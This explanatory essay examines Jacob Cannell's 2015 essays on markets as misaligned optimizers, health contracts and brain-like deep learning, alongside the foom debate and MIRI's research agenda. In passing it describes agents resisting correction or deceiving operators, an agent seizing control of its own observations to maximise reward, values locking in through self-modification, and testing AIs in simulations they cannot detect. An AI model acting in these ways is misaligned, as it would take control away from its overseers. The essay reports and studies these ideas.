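# Jacob Cannell's "The Unfriendly Superintelligence next door" and his case for brain-like deep learning as the path to AGI

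## What did Jacob Cannell publish in 2015, and what debate did the essays enter?

In 2015 Jacob Cannell published two essays on LessWrong, a web forum about human rationality where many regulars also worried about advanced AI. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, published on 24 June, argued that the brain acquires nearly all its abilities through one general learning process, and that similar artificial systems, scaled up, could reach human-level intelligence, perhaps soon. *The Unfriendly Superintelligence next door*, published on 2 July, argued that the market is a powerful optimizer with the wrong values when it comes to health, and proposed tradeable contracts that would make people's long-term health profitable.

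The July essay is about markets, though its title suggests a warning about a nearby AI company. Cannell does not forecast human-level AI in it, and he discusses machine learning mainly as a tool for traders in health contracts. He gives his views on how such AI might arrive in the June essay and in his comments that summer.

Cannell posts as jacob_cannell. In the June essay he says his view of the brain came from his own study of neuroscience and machine learning, and he calls the theory an amalgamation of other researchers' proposals. He also mentions an idea he had proposed five years earlier, that developers should test an AI in a simulated world without letting it know the world is simulated. He later wrote about the brain's efficiency, AI timelines and, in 2023, his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays were LessWrong's founding texts. Some of that disagreement was already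 visible in 2015, when Cannell pointed out in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that those essays relied on evolved modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of innate programs, each specialised for one task. He thought the evidence had turned against this view.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human at most intellectual tasks. An optimizer is any process that searches among possibilities for those that score well on some measure. Chess programs and natural selection are examples, and Cannell also counts markets.

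"Unfriendly" is LessWrong's older term for a powerful AI whose goals do not match human values. The word is easy to misread as a remark about power, as the economist Robin Hanson did in 2008 when he used it for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected, in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He used the word for a system's final values and behaviour, so a mind stronger than everything around it could still be friendly. Cannell's title depends on Yudkowsky's meaning, because his complaint is that the market is very capable and pursues the wrong thing.

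Cannell's proposed remedy is alignment. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Cannell also applied the term to institutions, and wrote of solving the alignment problem for health care.

### The foom debate

Cannell ends the June essay by taking a side in a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They argued about "foom", a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. They debated again in person in June 2011.

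Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the 2013 book, gives Hanson's probability of this as less than 1% and Yudkowsky's as more than 10%.

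Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe a scenario in which a small team reaches some new deep insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement then helps the AI find the next. His argument allowed this rise to take two years rather than a week. He held that intelligence is mostly architecture, meaning the basic design of the mind, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans built a technological civilization, which suggested to him that a modest change in design can bring an enormous change in ability.

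Sotala explains the feedback with a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, the total collected grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows as e^(m·t). Yudkowsky thought human progress had been more like the first case, because the brains doing the work stayed the same, and that an AI that redesigns itself would be like the second. He did not think anyone could write down and solve the real equation. He also allowed that self-improvement might fizzle out, as it had in EURISKO, an early program that rewrote its own rules of thumb until it found no more useful changes to make.

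Hanson answered that economists already knew of many such loops, and that none had let a single party take over the world. For example, more people means more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries work at a larger scale. His favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He thought the same of minds, and noted that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

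Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what Yudkowsky was claiming. Hanson read him as predicting growth of some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that did not sound right, and suggested some number of years to reach a critical point and a further two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology. Much of the remaining disagreement was about precedents. Hanson compared the arrival of AI with the coming of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky compared it with the origin of life and of human minds. Neither could point to an AI that had improved itself very far, so their arguments depended a lot on which comparison they chose.

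Cannell quotes with approval a post Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate, which said that future superintelligences will owe their abilities "mainly" to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition. Cannell thought the recent record of machine learning bore this out, but that record fits Hanson's view less closely than he suggests. Hanson's example of a content-first project was Cyc, which its builders had stocked with a large body of knowledge, and he expected machine intelligence to come first from copying individual human brains into computers. Yudkowsky, not Hanson, had insisted that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things rather than knowing lots of things. Cannell combined Hanson's view of where a superintelligence's abilities would come from with an emphasis on learning that sounds more like Yudkowsky.

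### What MIRI was working on

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2008 he feared that researchers with shallow insights would accidentally set off a foom. Their AI would modify itself haphazardly, and its values would drift until it became clever enough to protect them, when they would become permanent. He wanted designs whose goals would provably survive a billion rounds of self-modification.

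MIRI's 2015 programme appears to be an attempt to find the mathematics for that. MIRI's announcement of 23 December 2014, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, presented the Soares and Fallenstein report and six supporting papers. The report covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

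Soares and Fallenstein explain why they start with theory by describing an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought of that solution, and a simulation of the board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have found it. They argue that a superintelligence would find stranger solutions, so its builders would learn too little from its good behaviour in tests.

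Soares and Fallenstein's other example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a tree of all possible moves that the machine searches by backtracking. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they thought that order too risky where mistakes could cost lives.

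The agenda covers six topics.

| Topic | The question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? |
| Decision theory | How can an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason when it cannot compute every consequence of what it knows? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than itself? |
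| Corrigibility | What would make an agent accept correction or shutdown without resisting or deceiving its operators? |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want when they cannot write it down? |

The decision theory problem shows how abstract the work was. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the two cannot influence each other but will make the same choice. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it, so both betray. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for the logical link between the copies, and said nobody had a satisfactory one.

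Value learning was closer to the machine learning of the day. Nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in photographs, they observe, but a system can learn to do so from examples, and perhaps it could learn human values the same way. However, the examples can also fit values nobody intended. From pictures of happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad", an AI might conclude that humans value human-shaped things that look happy, and start building animatronic dolls.

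MIRI did not tie any of this to a date. Soares and Fallenstein thought the work was worth doing whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's summary under the agenda's later title, says that such systems may be many decades away and that little is known about their design.

### Deep learning in mid-2015

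Outside MIRI, deep learning was pulling ahead of other ways of building AI. It means training many-layered artificial neural networks on data instead of programming their behaviour by hand. Each unit in a network takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the result. The weights start out random, and so does the output. During training, a program computes the error between the output and the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error). After millions of steps, the lower layers of an image network respond to edges and the upper ones to whole objects, though no programmer has described either.

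The idea dated from the 1980s, but it worked only on small problems until faster graphics chips and bigger datasets made larger ones practical. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each photograph. A network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By early 2015 the best networks had an error rate of around 5%, close to that of a trained person on the same test.

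Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general learning systems, in January 2014. A year later DeepMind published an agent that learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Its network estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring, and training moved each estimate towards the points just won plus the best estimate for the next moment. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. The agent reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, and far outplayed the tester on some. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of moves before earning any points.

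It also needed the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game. A sceptic who replied to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected mainly that deep learning needed too much data to be a good model of the mind. Good image recognition took a dataset the size of ImageNet, and machine translation was still below human quality after training on a million pairs of translated sentences. People learn from far less data. Artificial networks were also much smaller than the brain. Cannell estimated that one graphics chip could run a network of about 10 million neurons, compared with roughly 100 billion in a human brain.

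People who worried about AI risk took deep learning seriously as engineering, but few based their plans on it. None of MIRI's six topics is about neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein list computer vision and language processing among the fields that humans could safely leave to later machines, since an AI would have its own reasons to improve them. In 2008, Yudkowsky saw only one plausible path to friendly AI, through researchers with strong insight into how their system thinks. On that view, success with deep learning would look like bad news, because the builders of a trained network cannot read its millions of weights. On LessWrong in the summer of 2015, some commenters accepted that deep learning would play a part in AGI but expected the missing abilities to come from new architectures, not from larger networks alone. Most deep learning researchers had little patience for talk of extinction.

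The two groups had some contact. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter on a formal measure of intelligence that scores an agent by the reward it collects across many environments. Soares and Fallenstein started from that measure and found a fault in it. If the reward depends only on what the agent observes, a capable enough agent will do best by seizing control of its own observations. The Atari player had this kind of reward, but in 2015 it was much too weak for the problem to appear in practice.

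## In what sense is the market an unfriendly superintelligence?

Cannell's July essay starts from the premise, which he expected LessWrong readers to share, that markets are powerful optimizers even though nobody directs them. Millions of people looking for profit find cheaper ways to make things, and better things to make. Cannell thinks this works well where profit and human values are aligned, as they mostly are for gadgets, but that the two diverge in health.

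A drug company earns money by selling drugs, and its customers' health and lifespan affect its income only indirectly. It can therefore profit from a subtly addictive drug or a dishonest advertising campaign. Cannell also sees health as mainly a problem of knowledge, because nobody fully understands how the body works. This knowledge is expensive to find and cheap to copy, so an investor can usually recover the cost only by turning it into something patentable, such as a pill. If the best treatment for an illness were an hour of sun a day, the company that discovered this would have nothing to sell.

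Governments respond with rules, for example on drug advertising. In Cannell's view, each rule blocks one harmful way of making money but leaves the motive unchanged, so lawmakers have to keep adding more. He takes the growing number of prohibitions as a sign that the goal itself is wrong, and concludes that reformers should change what the market pays for. That is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested players produce a desired result.

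Cannell overstates the importance of patents when he writes, "If you can't patent it, you can't profit from it." Gyms and vitamin sellers make money without patents, and governments fund research that no company would. A more plausible claim is that companies have little reason to pay for large trials of anything their competitors could also sell.

### The health contract

Cannell proposes a long-term contract on one person's health. The holder earns money while the person is healthy and loses money when the person is ill, much as an insurer collects premiums and pays claims. Unlike an insurance policy, the contract trades on an open market. Cannell does not settle how to measure health so that the contract tracks what people really want, and he admits that this is complicated.

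Some invented numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose a contract pays its holder 1,000 for a healthy year and costs the holder 3,000 for an ill one. If the chance of a healthy year is p, the contract is worth on average

1,000p − 3,000(1 − p) = 4,000p − 3,000.

At an 80% chance of health, that comes to 200 a year. Suppose a researcher finds simple advice that raises the chance to 85%, which makes the contract worth 400 a year. If she buys contracts on 10,000 people at the old price, publishes the advice and persuades everyone to follow it, her contracts gain 2 million a year in value. She doesn't need a patent or a product. But she has to buy before the news gets out, so this market gives her a reason to keep the advice secret until she has bought the contracts and to publicize it afterwards.

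Cannell thought people could trust health advertising in such a world because advertisers would lose money if their advice was bad. That holds only for advertisers who own contracts. A trader who bets against the contract, by selling it at 200 to buy back later, profits when its value falls. If the person's chance of a healthy year drops from 80% to 70%, the contract is worth −200 and the trader is 400 better off. The trader could cause such a drop by scaring the person away from a good treatment, and a trader with access to the person could harm them directly.

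Cannell saw part of the problem. He wrote that the system probably needs to be asymmetric, with some of the money that holders lose going to medical bills and some perhaps being destroyed. He did not explain why, but destroyed money gives nobody a motive to want an illness. However, traders could still bet on a fall in the price, because he wanted the contracts to trade freely.

### Hanson's earlier version

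In the top-scoring comment, a user called darius pointed out that Hanson had proposed much the same thing more than 20 years earlier. In *Buy Health, Not Health Care* (1994), Hanson suggested that people buy life and disability insurance from whoever provides their medical care. The provider pays if the patient dies, so it has a reason to keep the patient alive. Hanson worried that someone who values their own life at $10 million would pay enormous premiums to leave relatives far more money than they want to give, and that the relatives might be tempted to hasten the death to collect it. He therefore proposed that a "medical defense club" pay the premiums and receive the payout, while the patient pays the club a much smaller fee.

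Hanson's appendix shows why this should work. Let q be the chance that the patient dies, H the harm of death to the patient in money terms, I the insurance payout, w what the provider spends on care, f the premium and c the patient's fee to the club. Leaving out the patient's own efforts to stay healthy, the expected losses are:

| Party | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Patient | qH + c |
| Care provider | qI + w − f |
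| Club | f − qI − c |

If the patient sets the payout equal to the harm, I = H, then the provider does best by minimizing qH + w, as a patient who was their own doctor would. Competition pushes the losses of the provider and the club to zero, and adding their two rows then gives c = w, so the patient pays only what the care costs.

Because the club gains from a death, Hanson suggested using clubs on distant continents, clubs that do not know whose life they hold a stake in, or many clubs with a small stake each. Cannell replied to darius that Hanson's proposal was in the same vein as his own. Cannell had imagined fast, complex trading guided by machine learning, and he attributed much of the difference to the 20 years between the two proposals. Another difference, unrelated to technology, is that Hanson lets only people who cannot reach the patient bet on the patient's death, while Cannell's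 open market has no such restriction.

Hanson's idea has had little effect in practice. In *Buy Health Update*, written 29 years after the original, he counted four citations, one of them his own. He also described a study by the economists Ralph Koijen and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who asked 23 senior insurance executives why nobody sells life and health cover as one product. About 70% said that companies had always run the two as separate businesses, and 61% mentioned the difficulty of getting regulatory approval. Ordinary life insurance policies would also be too small. The average American policy pays between $101,000 and $278,000, depending on age and sex, while a life is usually valued at $2 million to $10 million, so an insurer would refuse many treatments that are worth their cost to the patient.

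### Objections from the thread

Several readers thought existing institutions already did what Cannell wanted. A commenter called Shmi summarised the proposal as letting insurers set the research agenda. Cannell answered that nobody can buy or sell a mispriced insurance policy, so a person who discovers something new about health cannot profit from it. TheAncientGeek said that taxpayer-funded health care is structured broadly like the contract, because a government gains when people stay alive and pay tax. Cannell agreed that governments are better aligned than markets, but thought them much less efficient, in particular because they are bad at working out who deserves credit for a discovery. This matters when anyone with an internet connection might have an idea worth billions.

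Other commenters pointed out another weakness in TheAncientGeek's comparison. A government that cared only about its budget would lose interest in people who will never work again. One reader from a country with public health care observed that a death would then cost the state less than a disability pension. TheAncientGeek replied that real governments don't do this, because voters object loudly to any sign that the system excludes a group. That is probably right, but it means that politics, not the financial incentive, keeps public health care humane. Cannell's contract could avoid the problem by paying the same for a healthy year at 85 as at 40, if someone were willing to fund it.

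buybuydandavis attacked the argument from the other side and denied that American health care is a market at all. On this view licensed monopolies use the government to overcharge people, and the only reform needed is to let a real market exist. Google would by now be analysing everyone's blood samples and giving them advice. TheAncientGeek predicted a flood of snake oil instead. buybuydandavis answered that customers could refuse to buy it and could sue over fraud, to which TheAncientGeek replied: "If you were still alive." Cannell stayed out of this exchange. Deregulation might well make tests and treatments cheaper, but it would not make easily copied knowledge more profitable, and that was his main complaint.

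Pentashagon raised the most serious practical objection, asking whether trading bots would wait outside MRI scanners to bet against people who had just learned they had cancer. Cannell said they would, because the market should absorb that information quickly. He added that a market with the right rules can in theory solve any computational problem. Pentashagon accepted that such rules might work in a closed game but doubted they would work in the outside world, where people can make money by corrupting the result.

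When pressed for details, Cannell described a simpler scheme in which the government would spend perhaps $10 billion a year on a public contest to predict new health data before its release. It would then use the winning models to estimate what would happen if, for example, a certain group took vitamin D. Pentashagon replied that sellers could promote a useless treatment until the placebo effect made their predictions come true, or that doctors could bet against a small group of patients and secretly poison them. Cannell did not answer. Hanson's precautions would help against the poisoners, but they seem hard to combine with a market that anyone can enter and that depends on detailed personal data.

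johnswentworth liked the essay as an example of bad incentives and tried to fill in the missing design. Investors would pay people to try a treatment. They would then receive regular payments for as long as those people enjoyed the promised benefit, and pay money back if the people fell ill later. A second market would let investors insure against the ordinary illnesses of age. The money would come from a charge on all participants, or from taxes. This would work even for a new diet, which anyone can copy for free, because people would sign up in order to get paid. It also gives the investor a clear stake in the patient's health. johnswentworth did not say how to stop others from betting the opposite way.

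### Sunlight and vitamin D

Cannell's example was the effect of too little sun, especially too little vitamin D, which the skin makes in sunlight. He disclosed that his father had started the Vitamin D Council and published research on the subject. He complained that mainstream trials gave people 400 international units (IU) a day or less and then reported no effect, when specialists such as his father thought people needed about 5,000 IU on average to replace sunlight.

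The commenter pianoforte611 defended the mainstream view with a trial of 36,282 women. In it, 528 women who took calcium and 400 IU of vitamin D developed breast cancer, compared with 546 who took a placebo. pianoforte611 thought the difference was due to chance. Cannell thought it was weak evidence for vitamin D, and asked whether pianoforte611 would bet against him on a repeat of the trial. ChristianKl then suggested betting on VITAL, a trial already under way with a larger dose.

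In *Vitamin D supplements and prevention of cancer and cardiovascular disease* (Manson, 2019), researchers randomly assigned 25,871 Americans, men aged 50 or over and women aged 55 or over, to 2,000 IU of vitamin D a day or a placebo, and followed them for a median of 5.3 years. Cancer developed in 793 people on vitamin D and 824 on placebo. The two groups also had similar rates of heart attack, stroke, death from heart disease and death from any cause. Fewer people on vitamin D died of cancer (hazard ratio 0.83, a 17% lower rate), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.02, so the difference could have been due to chance.

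A follow-up analysis was a little more encouraging. In *Effect of Vitamin D3 Supplements on Development of Advanced Cancer*, Chandler, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that 1.7% of the vitamin D group developed metastatic or fatal cancer, against 2.1% of the placebo group. The benefit appeared only in people of normal weight. The researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made, and advised caution. Breast cancer, the subject of the argument in the thread, was about equally common in both groups, with 124 cases on vitamin D and 122 on placebo.

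VITAL answers part of Cannell's objection. He had complained about the dose in an earlier trial and said the pills barely changed blood levels of vitamin D. VITAL used five times that dose, which, according to *Vitamin D in Cancer Prevention*, raised average levels from 29.8 to 41.8 nanograms per millilitre within a year. But 2,000 IU is still well short of 5,000, and most participants had enough vitamin D to begin with. Cannell had also said in the thread that a few years of supplements late in life would probably not prevent most cancers, and that the proper comparison was between lifetimes, which a trial can hardly test.

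The trial closest to what he asked for is TARGET-D, which researchers presented at a conference (American Heart Association, 2025). They adjusted each patient's dose until blood levels passed 40 nanograms per millilitre, and about half the treated patients needed more than 5,000 IU a day. Among 630 people with heart disease, the treatment did not significantly reduce the main outcome of death, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure. The treated group had 52% fewer heart attacks, but the trial was small, so that finding needs repeating. A 2026 meta-analysis of nine trials with 114,379 participants, cited in *The Proposed Vitamin D–Homocysteine Relationship in Cardiometabolic Health*, found no significant reduction in cardiovascular disease.

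In *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, Dalamaga, Emfietzoglou and colleagues (2026) compared the trials with observational and genetic studies. They conclude that vitamin D helps people who are short of it, modestly reducing cancer deaths and respiratory infections in addition to its known benefits for bones. The evidence does not consistently support an effect on heart disease or obesity. Cannell had called the link with body weight the first key question, and was impressed by an Italian study in which overweight people lost more weight on higher doses. He was right that dose and starting level matter, but he probably overestimated the benefits.

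This history also shows a flaw in his prediction contest. Low vitamin D is correlated with many illnesses, so a model that used it would be good at predicting who falls ill. But as pianoforte611 pointed out, active people get more sun and are also thinner and healthier, so the same model could badly overestimate what a supplement would do. The tradeable contract is less vulnerable to this error, because its holder gains nothing unless people's health improves. Public money from the US National Institutes of Health was already paying for VITAL, a large test of a question Cannell thought the current system could not handle well. The trial had enrolled its last participants more than a year before he wrote.

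### How far the comparison goes

Gunnar_Zarncke told Cannell that the title was misleading because it fitted only the opening. Cannell agreed that he had written two posts in one and asked for a better title, but said the existing one related to the overall metaphor. Others had used the metaphor before. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial intelligent agents that share the world with humans, and a LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us*, called them a kind of unfriendly AI.

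TheAncientGeek objected to the word "unfriendly", saying that the health care system will not kill everyone and that the word was coming to cover too many things. tegid replied that the word fits in its usual LessWrong sense, which is about values, and that the system is luckily either not powerful enough or not misaligned enough to kill us all. The objection is still important because a reader who hears "unfriendly superintelligence" will think of something that people could not stop.

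Yudkowsky has argued that corporations, at least, are nothing like an unfriendly superintelligence. They beat any individual at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but not at work that has to happen in one head. A company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have found its best player among the staff but would not have played much better than that person. A corporation thinks no faster than its employees and cannot redesign their brains. Its executives also have their own interests, including staying out of prison, and few would go along with a plan that killed everybody. AISafety.info similarly concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

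Yudkowsky's argument is less decisive when applied to the market, which was Cannell's subject. Yudkowsky treats the share prices of large companies as efficient, meaning that nobody can reliably predict where they are wrong, even though the companies often do stupid things. A market can therefore outperform every individual at setting a price. But it has no plan and no awareness that lawmakers are trying to change it. Companies often succeed in lobbying against reforms that would cost them money, but a legislature that passes a new patent law does not have to outwit one unified mind. Cannell's market fits the description of a misaligned optimizer, but it is superintelligent only in its ability to gather information into prices.

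Yudkowsky's reassurance depends heavily on corporations consisting of people, and that may change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, those systems could drift away from what people want without any AI seizing power, and votes and consumer choices would count for less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even so, they describe how Cannell's comparison could become more accurate over time.

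They also bear on the remedies in the thread. TheAncientGeek relied on the government's interest in healthy taxpayers, which would weaken if machines did most of the taxable work. A health contract has the advantage of making human health valuable to investors even if nobody needs the humans. But somebody has to pay the 1,000 for each healthy year, and johnswentworth's two suggested sources, participants' fees and taxes, both depend on people keeping enough income or political power to continue the payments.

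## Why did Cannell expect brain-like deep learning to lead to AGI?

Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain acquires nearly all its abilities through one general learning process. If so, engineers need a good learning algorithm, enough computing power to run it at the scale of a brain, and suitable experience to train it on, without having to work out how people see, talk or plan.

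### The machine and its rival

Cannell defines an untrained universal learning machine by three parts. The prior is what the machine has built in before it sees any data. Formally, it is a weighting over all the programs the machine could end up running, which makes some easier to learn than others. The initial utility function scores outcomes as better or worse. The learning algorithm uses experience to shift weight towards programs that should score well. Because better learning leads to better scores, the machine can also improve how it learns.

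Taste is an example of how the parts work together. Babies are born with simple taste detectors and a rough preference for some tastes over others. As they grow up, signals from digestion and general health refine that preference, and many adults come to enjoy coffee and beer.

Cannell associates the rival view, evolved modularity, with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. On this view, innate programs handle tasks such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. Both views allow for some learning and some inheritance, but they differ on how much of the detail comes from the genes. Cannell points out that a genome could specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons, but not the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human one. He thinks the human genome describes a few kinds of module, which are repeated as the brain grows. The main visual area has 200 million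 neurons, but it may need no more genetic instructions than a much smaller area.

This limits how much detail genes can carry, though a short instruction can still have a large effect. V_V, the sceptic who had complained about deep learning's need for data, pointed out that a newborn horse walks within hours. Cannell replied that the brainstem has inborn circuits for movement, and he told another commenter that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learning machine. These concessions make his theory more believable but harder to test. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected that a brain could be 99.999% hard-wired, with a large memory attached, and still count as able to learn anything. Cannell's theory therefore depends on the claim that the prior is tiny compared with what a person learns.

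The brain also needs a way to control which parts of the cortex, its folded outer layer, work together at any moment. Cannell assigns this role to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that all vertebrates have. In his simplified picture, they open and close links between cortical modules, which lets the brain carry out a series of steps. With N modules there are N² possible links, and a fully connected controller would need (N²)² connections, or 100 million for 100 modules. He assumes the real controller uses far fewer. Loosemore liked the general idea but said the same circuits could be interpreted in many other ways.

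### Evidence from brains and from deep learning

If the cortex is a general learner, a region should be able to do work it did not evolve to do. Cannell's best-known example is an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex and began to work as a visual area. It did not work as well as normal visual cortex, which Cannell thought might be because the surgery was crude.

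He also cites Thaler and colleagues' 2011 study of blind people who locate objects by the echoes of their own clicks. Brain scans showed that they process the echoes mainly in cortex that sighted people use for vision. Echolocation requires fast coordination of movement and hearing, and Cannell argues that the brain must learn all of it.

V_V suggested that the brain might be sending the signals on to the original specialised regions, which were still intact. Cannell answered that the researchers had measured activity in the repurposed regions directly. Another commenter noted that these examples all replace one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had seen a more drastic swap, such as motor cortex taking over a sensory job. Cannell vaguely remembered something like that but had no specific example. He called the evidence "decisive" against evolved modularity, at least in the cortex.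 That claim is too strong, because the experiments only show that sensory areas are flexible. This rules out the most rigid kind of modularity but gives little evidence about whether people have inborn help with language or planning.

Cannell also drew support from deep learning. Researchers were using similar training methods for pictures, speech and Atari games, and a network's designers specified little beyond its general layout and a few settings. He took this as evidence that a learner should have "just a little" prior knowledge. Some trained networks had also developed features like those in the cortex. V_V warned that people tend to claim the brain works like whatever AI technique is in fashion, and noted that nobody had found the brain using backpropagation, the standard way of training networks. Cannell agreed that backpropagation was biologically implausible, but claimed that deep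 learning showed how complex circuits could arise from a simple learning rule, whichever rule the brain uses.

Cannell wrote that deep learning had proved simple priors and general learning to be a path to AGI, "perhaps the only viable path". No one had yet built AGI this way. Cannell called DeepMind's Atari player an early universal learning machine. When V_V replied that it could not plan more than a few frames ahead, Cannell said he had got ahead of himself, since the program had no general memory.

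### How many graphics chips make a brain?

Cannell's forecast depends on a comparison of sizes. He put one graphics chip at 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses (the connections between neurons), and a brain at 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Both ratios are 10,000, so about 10,000 chips would match a brain.

A reader estimated that the brain has 150 trillion synapses and would take 15,000 chips to match, and asked why Cannell had earlier suggested only 1,000. Cannell replied that an AGI would not need to copy the brain's circuits exactly. Neurons are slow, so the brain does much of its work in parallel across very wide circuits, whereas fast chips can do the same work with fewer parts in more steps. Synapses are also noisy and partly redundant. He guessed that highly efficient future technology could match a brain with around 10¹³ operations a second or fewer, the output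 of about ten 2015 chips.

When the reader pressed him, Cannell called the figures in his essay a gross oversimplification and offered a formula:

B × C = M × F × N

Here C is the number of calculations the hardware can do per second, M is the number of copies of the network, F is the number of times each copy updates per second, N is the number of synapses in each copy, and B is the efficiency of the software. A 2015 chip could do about 10¹² calculations per second, enough for 100 copies of a billion-synapse network at 10 updates per second. A single copy on the same chip would reach only about 50 updates per second, because moving data wastes most of the chip's capacity and lowers B to 0.05.

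Cannell thought 10 trillion synapses at 100 updates a second was realistic for a brain. A hundred copies would need 100,000 chips, or his 1,000 per copy. That figure assumes a tenth of the synapses he gave for a real brain, and it holds only if someone runs many copies together. He admitted that a 100,000-chip machine would be bigger than any existing supercomputer, and that programmers probably couldn't get that many chips to work together efficiently.

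A month later, Tim Dettmers (2015) was far less optimistic in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, which he subtitled "Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near". He agreed that slow computers had held back good ideas from the 1990s until graphics chips made them practical, but he doubted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of brain-like computing power by about 2020 and human-level AI by 2030. A reader of a later discussion, *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, understood him to require about 10²¹ operations a second, or 1,000 times the power of an exaflop computer.

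| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | 2015 graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, efficient future technology | 10¹³ or fewer | 10 or fewer |
| Cannell, working figure | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| Cannell's neuron and synapse counts | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |
| Dettmers, as the later reader understood him | 10²¹ | 1 billion |

Estimates of this kind vary so much because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity counts as computation. Cannell treats a synapse roughly as one number to multiply and add. If the chemistry inside each cell is also an important part of the computation, the total can be many orders of magnitude higher. The brain's true figure may also be the wrong target, since an artificial system could reach the same abilities with less computation.

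### What Cannell concluded

Cannell gave no date, but he wrote that the goal "could soon be within the reach of a large organization" and that brain-like AGI "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly". Even with the brain's computing power, researchers would still have to find a design that worked.

In the comments he estimated the cost of that search. He supposed that 100 researchers had spent 40 years on artificial vision and tested ten designs a year each, which makes 40,000 trials. A whole mind might take about 20 times as many, which he rounded up to a million. If each trial lasted ten simulated years and each simulated year took ten chip-years, the search would use 100 million chip-years, or $100 billion at $1,000 per chip-year. With 1,000 chips per brain instead of ten, the cost rises to $10 trillion. So "within reach" depended on his most optimistic estimate, ten chips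 per brain, and even $100 billion was an enormous amount for one company in 2015.

The reader also asked how fast the first AGI would be, suggesting that if 1,000 chips equalled one person, a company that spent $100 million on 100,000 chips could run an AGI at 100 times human speed. Cannell said that sounded about right, but that the research would come first. If the $100 billion were spread over five years, its owners would end up with hardware for about a million AGIs. The AGIs would also learn faster than a human organization, because all the copies could share what each one learned.

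Cannell expected training data to shape what a universal learner becomes. One trained on images becomes a visual system, and one raised in something like a human body and world should become something like a human mind. This was the basis of his plan to test AIs in simulated worlds. Developers would start with worlds that have no computers, move the designs that behave well to more advanced simulations, and only then release them into the real world.

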